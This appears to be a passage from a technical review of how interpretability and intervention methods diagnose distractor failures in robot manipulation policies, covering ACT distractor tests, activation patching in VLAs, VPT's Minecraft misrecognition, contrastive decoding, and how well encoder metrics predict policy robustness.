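A map of influential regions does not show what mistake the robot will make. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) added objects that resembled the correct ones and recorded the stage at which the robot went wrong. They trained ACT, a policy that predicts short sequences of actions, on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of two tasks. Both tasks required the robot to pick up an object and put it in a container, which stayed in one place in the first task and moved between trials in the second. The demonstrations contained no competing objects.

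They divided success into three stages:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{pick}) \times P(\text{lift} \mid \text{pick}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{pick, lift})$$

In the second task, ACT succeeded 99.7% of the time without distractors. With three extra objects of the target's colour, it picked up the correct object only 39.2% of the time. After a correct pick, it still lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after lifting it, placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers that matched the correct container's shape, it picked up the correct object 97.5% of the time, but after lifting it, placed it correctly only 33.9% of the time.

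The policy could still perform the movements but often directed them at the wrong object. Either shape or colour was enough to find the target, so the demonstrations did not favour one cue over the other. Chavan and colleagues caution that the stronger effect of colour on picking and of shape on placing may be specific to the objects they used.

With all types of distractor present, success fell to 39.5% in the first task and 14.0% in the second. On a real robot arm without distractors, ACT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials of the first task and 16 of 20 of the second. It failed all 40 trials with distractors.

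Pasting artificial distractors into the training images raised the policy's success rate in simulations with distractors to 100% on the first task and 64% on the second. A fuller method, which also trained the policy's attention and gave it cropped pictures of the correct object and container, reached 94.5% and 88.5%. In a separate test, replacing the picture of the target with one of a distractor made the robot choose the distractor in 35% to 91% of trials, compared with 0% to 1% before the swap. This shows that the picture influenced the robot's choice.

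Insensitivity to distractors was not enough to solve the second task. When distractors appeared, the internal states of the policy trained only with pasted distractors changed less than those of the fuller method. But its states also separated the container's possible positions less clearly. After lifting the object, it placed it correctly 66% of the time, compared with 100% for the fuller method.

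### Replacing internal states

Activation patching applies the same principle inside the network. A researcher runs the policy on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run (the "donor") into the other (the "recipient"), and lets the recipient run continue. In the cup and bowl example, we could do this without masking an image, by copying only the second number of the embedding from a scene where the bowl is 10 cm farther to the right. The recipient's reach would shift by 9 cm.

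*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this method to π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Each scene has two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction names one of them. The donor run has the objects in swapped positions, a different object in the instruction, or both. All runs in a comparison use the same noise. The measured effect is

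$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_{\text{o}})\cdot(\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_{\text{o}})}{\|\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_{\text{o}}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{o}}$ is the recipient's original path, $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ is its path after the replacement, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ is its path when the instruction names the other object. If the original path ends 10 cm left of centre, the reference path 10 cm right and the patched path 4 cm right, $E$ is about 0.7 at the endpoint, because the patch moved the endpoint 14 of the 20 cm towards the reference. A movement at right angles to the line between the original and reference endpoints gives $E = 0$, so the measure can miss other changes in behaviour.

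Suppose the recipient's task is to pick up the apple on the left. The donor scene has the objects swapped, and its instruction names the banana, which is now on the left. Copying the early image tokens sends the recipient's reach to the right, because the apple is there in the donor's layout. Copying the early token for "banana" also sends it to the right, because the banana is there in the recipient's own scene. But copying the information passed to the action network in any layer has almost no effect, with $E$ between −0.022 and 0.022. By that point, the model has combined the object's name with the layout to get a target location, which is on the left in both runs.

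The action network in each VLA gets most of this information from one to three neighbouring layers. A version of MolmoBot trained with only three of the 36 connections between its language model and action network succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the full model. After the same amount of further training, a model that kept only the connection at layer 24 succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% for one that kept only the connection at layer 12.

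The patching experiments covered only the first moment of each episode, with 13 pairs of objects in two possible positions. They changed the positions of potential targets, not the background. To test whether a policy relies on a tablecloth, a researcher would need donor and recipient scenes that differ only in the tablecloth, and would copy only the table's tokens from one to the other. A lack of effect would not rule out reliance, just as it would not after deleting a probe's direction.

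### The villager under the leaves

Some failures are easiest to find by building a scene to provoke them. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video and then from practice. VPT normally starts a game by chopping the nearest tree. The researchers knew that vision models often recognise objects by spurious features, so they looked for villagers, the game's human-like characters, standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but the villagers quickly ran away.

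Jucys and colleagues then held a villager in brown clothes in place with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs overhead. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. They conclude that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. Finding out which of the brown clothes, leaves, logs and lack of movement mattered would require changing them one at a time.

VPT's actions are partly random, which makes single episodes misleading. In one episode, the researchers gave it enough wood to make a crafting table, but it dropped the wood and went to find more trees. When they tried to record this behaviour, it took more than 500 episodes to happen again. For finer tests, they replayed recorded images and compared the probabilities VPT assigned to each action, which stay the same whenever the same images are replayed.

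In one such test, each of 8,192 outputs of VPT's attention heads was set to zero, one at a time. These changes had a noticeable effect only when VPT was uncertain what to do, and not when its probability of attacking was already close to 0% or 100%. If an intervention has no effect, it may therefore be only because the policy was already certain of its action.

The researchers also tried to prevent the attacks by allowing VPT to strike only when it was at least 99% certain. In a preliminary test, VPT left the villager alone and chopped a tree, but then got stuck trying to dig through the grass.

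### Using interventions to correct a policy

Interventions can also help improve a policy. Zhu and colleagues blurred small blocks of the camera images and trained a small network to predict which blocks most affected the policy's error. They then trained the policy to direct its attention to those blocks. On four tasks that require precision, such as inserting a straw and plugging in a connector, the average success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5%.

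This method could reinforce a spurious correlation, because it finds what the policy already uses rather than what the task requires. In the cup and bowl example, removing the bowl would usually increase the error more than removing the cup, so the method would train the policy to attend more to the bowl.

Policy Contrastive Decoding, by Wu and colleagues, takes a different approach and needs no further training. At each step, it runs the policy once on the camera image $o$ and once on a copy $\hat{o}$ without the target object. It then combines the two sets of action probabilities:

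$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{o})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the cup is on the right, but the policy assigns a probability of 60% to reaching left and 40% to reaching right. Without the cup in the image, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected weights are $0.6 \times 0.6/0.8 = 0.45$ for left and $0.4 \times 0.4/0.2 = 0.8$ for right. After rescaling, the probability of reaching right is 64%.

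The formula strengthens the object's influence without removing the background's. If the two make separate contributions $f(a)$ and $g(a)$, so that $\pi(a \mid o) \propto f(a)\,g(a)$ and $\pi(a \mid \hat{o}) \propto g(a)$, then

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto f(a)^{1+\alpha}\,g(a)$$

A person or an object detector marks the target in the first image. One program then tracks the target through the episode, and another replaces it with plausible background. For policies that produce sample actions instead of probabilities, Wu and colleagues draw 24 samples and estimate a smooth distribution for each part of the action.

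The experiments covered three policies on nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials per task. One was Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on data from many robots.

| Policy | Average success without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Octo | 13.8% | 17.9% |
| π0 | 63.9% | 69.6% |

Not every task improved, and Octo's success at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%. All three inpainting methods that Wu and colleagues tried raised average success, so the gains did not depend on which one was used. The best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.2 for π0 to 1.0 for Octo. They compared these values on the same nine tasks, which may slightly exaggerate the gains, but every positive value they tried helped on average.

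On six real-robot tasks, the correction increased π0's average success rate by 108% in relative terms, while the time to complete a task rose by 24%. Some of the success rates were very low initially. For example, success at stacking cubes rose from 5% to 10%, or from one to two successes in 20 trials.

*DIVA* (2026) describes a related method that weakens distracting regions in both the image and the model's internal states as the task proceeds. Wu and colleagues' method leaves those regions in place, so it works only if the target object already influences the policy. If a policy follows the bowl and ignores the cup completely, removing the cup from the image doesn't change the action probabilities, so the correction has no effect.

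## How well do these measurements predict which policies will fail?

Measuring a frozen encoder takes minutes, while interventions need a trained policy and many trials. If such a measurement could rank encoders by how well their policies cope with a changed scene, researchers could rule out poor encoders before training any policies. Several studies have each compared 7 to 15 encoders to see whether these measurements predict policy success, some in changed scenes and others under ordinary conditions.

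### Fifteen encoders in changed scenes

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 15 frozen encoders, ten vision transformers and five ResNets. The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave and hammering a nail. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations. With two camera angles and three random seeds per task, there were 60 policies for each encoder. They ran every policy in its training scene and in ten altered versions with different lighting, different textures, or one, three or nine added objects.

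Four of the encoders came from robotics research: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. R3M and VIP did better than the standard encoders in the training scenes but lost this advantage in the altered ones. The best of the four ranked seventh among the 15. With the smaller MVP encoder, average success fell from 39.86% to 6.63%.

Burns and colleagues then checked which of four measurements predicted an encoder's average success in the altered scenes:

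- success in the training scene;
- the accuracy of a linear probe that classifies ImageNet photographs;
- shape bias, which is how often a classifier goes by shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another;
- how closely the encoder's attention matches the outlines of objects, for vision transformers only.

For the last measurement, they averaged the class token's attention over all heads in the last layer and turned the result into a mask $A$. The Jaccard index compares this mask with the area $B$ that the object really covers:

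$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the object covers 10 patches, the mask covers 20, and they share 6. Together they cover 24 patches, so $J = 6/24 = 0.25$. A perfect match scores 1. A mask covering all 196 patches would include the whole object but score only 10/196, or about 0.05.

Among vision transformers, the Jaccard index had a strong positive correlation with success in the altered scenes, while ImageNet accuracy and shape bias predicted it poorly. Success in the training scene partly predicted success in the altered scenes, with exceptions such as the smaller MVP encoder. Encoders with a high Jaccard index also kept the highest success rates as more objects were added. In one example from Burns and colleagues, distractors reduced success by 37% with an encoder whose attention outlined objects and by 85% with one whose attention did not.

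The comparison between the Jaccard index and ImageNet accuracy is not quite fair, because five encoders had no ready-made ImageNet probe. That left seven vision transformers for ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, compared with ten for the Jaccard index. All three missing transformers were MAE models, including the one whose success fell to 6.63%. If these three had a low index and low success, including them would strengthen the index's correlation. Comparing the measurements on the same seven transformers would show whether it did. Shape bias correlated strongly with success among ResNets, but only three ResNets had probes.

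The researchers also calculated the index on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of ordinary labelled photographs, so it describes a general trait of the encoder and does not show where the encoder attends in the robot's scene. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) applies the same index to robot videos, comparing Grad-CAM maps with masks of the gripper and objects. For vision transformers, these maps have to come from before the last attention layer, because the output depends only on the final class token and the final patch tokens therefore have zero gradients.

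To test their finding on a real robot, Burns and colleagues trained two policies to pick up a screwdriver, using 50 demonstrations. One policy started from MVP and the other from MoCo-v3, a general-purpose encoder with a high Jaccard index. They then changed the light's direction and the screwdriver's position. The MoCo-v3 policy succeeded in four of ten attempts and the MVP policy in none. If the encoder made no difference, all four successes would go to the same policy about 9% of the time. The MVP policy had trouble locating the screwdriver, but either the new positions or the new lighting could have caused this. It is unclear whether the encoders stayed frozen in this test.

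### Attention on the robot's own task

Tsagkas and colleagues used images from expert demonstrations of the robot's task to measure the share of attention that fell on the robot arm and the objects it had to handle. Across seven vision transformers, this share had a correlation of 0.81 with success under new lighting and table textures.

They also measured how widely the attention was spread, using the entropy of the heatmap:

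$$H = -\sum_j A_j \log_2 A_j$$

Policies with more concentrated attention tended to do better in the altered scenes, where the correlation between attention entropy and success was −0.87. Entropy is 2 bits when attention is spread equally over four patches and 7.6 bits when it is spread equally over all 196.

Entropy does not depend on where the attention falls. Attention spread evenly over four patches of bare wall has the same entropy, 2 bits, as attention spread evenly over four patches of a cup. Yet entropy predicted success about as well as the share of attention on the robot and objects did. With so few encoders, the results cannot show whether the location of the attention matters in addition to how concentrated it is.

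The plots show each encoder twice, with and without AFA, the trained pooling layer. The points without AFA describe the encoder's own attention, while those with AFA appear to describe the trained query's attention. Combining the two groups can create a correlation that neither has by itself. Suppose attention and success are unrelated within each group, but AFA raises both by $D$ within-group standard deviations. The correlation over all the points is then

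$$r = \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 4}$$

which is 0.5 for $D = 2$ and 0.8 for $D = 4$. Tsagkas and colleagues drew a trend line for each group and one for all the points, but they do not say which points the reported correlations cover.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio from the previous section had a correlation of similar size, −0.77, but that figure compared tasks for a single model.

### Ordinary success and robustness are different targets

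A policy's success rate in an altered scene depends partly on its success rate in the original scene. Suppose altering the scene lowers the success rate from 40% to 20% with one encoder and from 80% to 30% with another. The second policy still succeeds more often in the altered scene, but it has lost a larger share of its original success rate. A measurement that predicts success in the original scene may therefore also predict success in the altered scene without predicting how far the success rate will drop.

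A set of linear probes is the best-tested predictor of ordinary success. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a simulator's state the probes could recover from nine frozen encoders. That state includes each object's position, orientation, size and material, along with the scene's lighting, the robot's joint angles and the gripper's pose.

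To predict an object's state, they averaged the encoder's features inside a box around the object and applied a linear layer. For the scene's state, they averaged features over the whole image. They then rescaled the scores for each property $a$, so that the best encoder got 1 and the worst got 0, and averaged over all the properties:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \frac{r_a - w_a}{b_a - w_a}$$

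Here $r_a$ is the encoder's raw score on property $a$, $b_a$ and $w_a$ are the best and worst raw scores of any encoder on that property, and $n$ is the number of properties. Because the scale depends on the best and worst encoders, adding another encoder can change how the others rank.

The researchers then trained a policy on each encoder with 50 demonstrations per task. The environments were MetaWorld, the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa, and SimplerEnv, which imitates two real robot set-ups. The table gives the correlation of each measurement with the policies' success:

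| Environment | State decoding | Segmentation | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.691 | −0.268 | 0.587 | −0.905 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.527 | 0.242 | −0.291 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | −0.475 | −0.660 | 0.633 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.688 | 0.048 | −0.250 | 0.286 |

State decoding was the only measurement with a clearly positive correlation with policy success in all four environments. It took about 4 minutes for a ResNet, compared with about 30 hours to train and test the full policy in MetaWorld. Training a policy on five demonstrations and testing it thoroughly predicted success better in MetaWorld (a correlation of 0.885), but it took about 10 hours and its correlation was at most 0.35 in the other environments. The policy's error on held-out actions correlated only weakly with success in every environment, at most 0.47 in either direction.

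The poor segmentation results do not contradict Burns and colleagues' findings. Dong and colleagues trained a small network to outline objects from the encoder's features, whereas Burns and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index from the encoder's attention without further training. The two studies also predicted different kinds of success. RoboCasa's test scenes differ from its training scenes, but Dong and colleagues did not measure how much this difference reduced each policy's success.

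An encoder can score higher on state decoding by retaining irrelevant information. For example, the score rises if a probe can read the lighting accurately, although a policy might then depend on the lighting. Leaving lighting out of the score hardly changed the correlations (0.666 in MetaWorld and 0.760 in RoboCasa). The probes also receive a box showing where each object is, while the policy must locate the objects without one.

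Dong and colleagues also tested subsets of the properties. The best combination for MetaWorld, object orientation and joint angles, raised the correlation to 0.870. The best for RoboCasa, object position and size, gave a correlation of 0.854. But seven groups of properties allow 127 combinations, and picking the best of them for the same nine encoders will almost always produce a higher correlation. The two best combinations shared no properties, so neither is a good guide to a new environment.

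They also tested whether better state information causes policies to succeed more often. They fine-tuned five encoders on MetaWorld to predict the simulator's state as well as the action, and success rose for all five, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Better state information can therefore improve performance in unaltered scenes, but the experiment did not test altered ones.

### Comparing embeddings with movements

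Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, propose a measurement that needs no probe. They take thousands of recorded robot episodes and find each episode's $k$ nearest neighbours twice, first by comparing embeddings and then by comparing the robot's movements. The basic measure is the average overlap between the two sets:

$$m = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathcal{N}_{\text{sensory}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_{\text{motor}}(i)\big|$$

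If 3 of an episode's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both sets, its overlap is 0.3. The published score, $S^2$, is a centred and normalised version of this measure.

One of their tests compared the $S^2$ scores of 14 frozen encoders with success rates that an earlier study measured on 21 tasks. When policies learned most tasks from a single demonstration, the correlation between $S^2$ and success was 0.677. With the largest number of demonstrations, it fell to 0.236. Xie and colleagues suggest that more demonstrations let a policy make up for a weaker encoder. For policies that learned by trial and error from task rewards, the correlations were between −0.193 and −0.002. How well the score predicts success therefore depends on how the policy learns, even when the encoders are the same.

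A spurious correlation in the recorded episodes could raise $S^2$. Suppose the robot always reaches left for the cup on an oak table and right on a white one. An encoder that represented only the table's colour would place episodes with similar movements close together, so it would score better than chance. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether an encoder represents the cup's position or just the table's colour.

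The correlation also depends on how many time steps are compared. For five policies on real robots, $S^2$ had a correlation of 0.831 with success when Xie and colleagues compared movements over 110 time steps, a length they describe as exploratory. With the length they had chosen in advance, 7 steps, the correlation was 0.429, which could easily occur by chance with only five policies.

### Why a correlation across encoders does not diagnose one policy

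The number of encoders limits all these results. Thousands of trials can make each encoder's success rate precise, but each encoder still provides only one data point. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, counting each encoder once and treating encoders as independent:

| Measurement | Success predicted | Encoders | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on robot and objects | Altered scenes | 7 | 0.81 | 0.15 to 0.97 |
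| Attention entropy | Altered scenes | 7 | −0.87 | −0.98 to −0.34 |
| State decoding, MetaWorld | Ordinary | 9 | 0.691 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| State decoding, Google robot | Ordinary | 9 | 0.871 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| $S^2$, fewest demonstrations | Ordinary | 14 | 0.677 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| $S^2$, most demonstrations | Ordinary | 14 | 0.236 | −0.34 to 0.68 |

Even a strong correlation may not carry over to another environment. In MetaWorld, shape bias had a correlation of −0.905 with success. With nine independent encoders, a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. With the Google robot, the correlation was +0.633.

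The encoders are not really independent either, because many share an architecture, training method or dataset. The ten vision transformers in Burns and colleagues' study include three of the MAE type and two sizes of MoCo-v3. MoCo-v3 and DINO learned from images with altered colours and added blur, while the two MVP encoders learned from unaltered images. Training on altered images could have made encoders more robust and also made their attention follow objects, in which case the Jaccard index would partly indicate how an encoder was trained. Altered training images cannot fully explain robustness, because a vision transformer did much better in altered scenes than a ResNet with the same DINO training.

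The correlation between $S^2$ and success also depends partly on related models. It was 0.717 across 12 VLAs, but five of these were variants from one project. Without those five, it fell to 0.526, which is not statistically significant with only seven models.

A correlation can still help with choosing an encoder. If the measurement and success both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the encoder with the better score also has the higher success rate is

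$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The chance of correctly picking which of two encoders has the higher success rate is 80% for a correlation of 0.81, 74% for 0.677 and 58% for 0.236, against 50% for a coin toss. Predicting the success rate itself is harder. With a correlation of 0.81, the typical error is still 59% as large as the error from guessing the average for every encoder.

These figures are based on averages over many tasks, and the ranking of encoders can differ on a particular task. In MetaWorld, an encoder trained on labelled photographs had a higher state-decoding score than CLIP (0.71 against 0.62) and a higher average success rate (65% against 56%). But on the task of picking an object out of a bin, CLIP succeeded 86% of the time and the other encoder 66%, so choosing the encoder with the higher score would have given worse results on that task.

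The studies of altered scenes also leave out spurious correlations like the one in the cup and bowl example. They test new lighting, textures and objects, but not what happens when something that predicted the action in training no longer predicts it. Heads A and B in that example share a frozen encoder, so they have the same Jaccard index, attention entropy, state-decoding score and $S^2$, although only head B follows the bowl.
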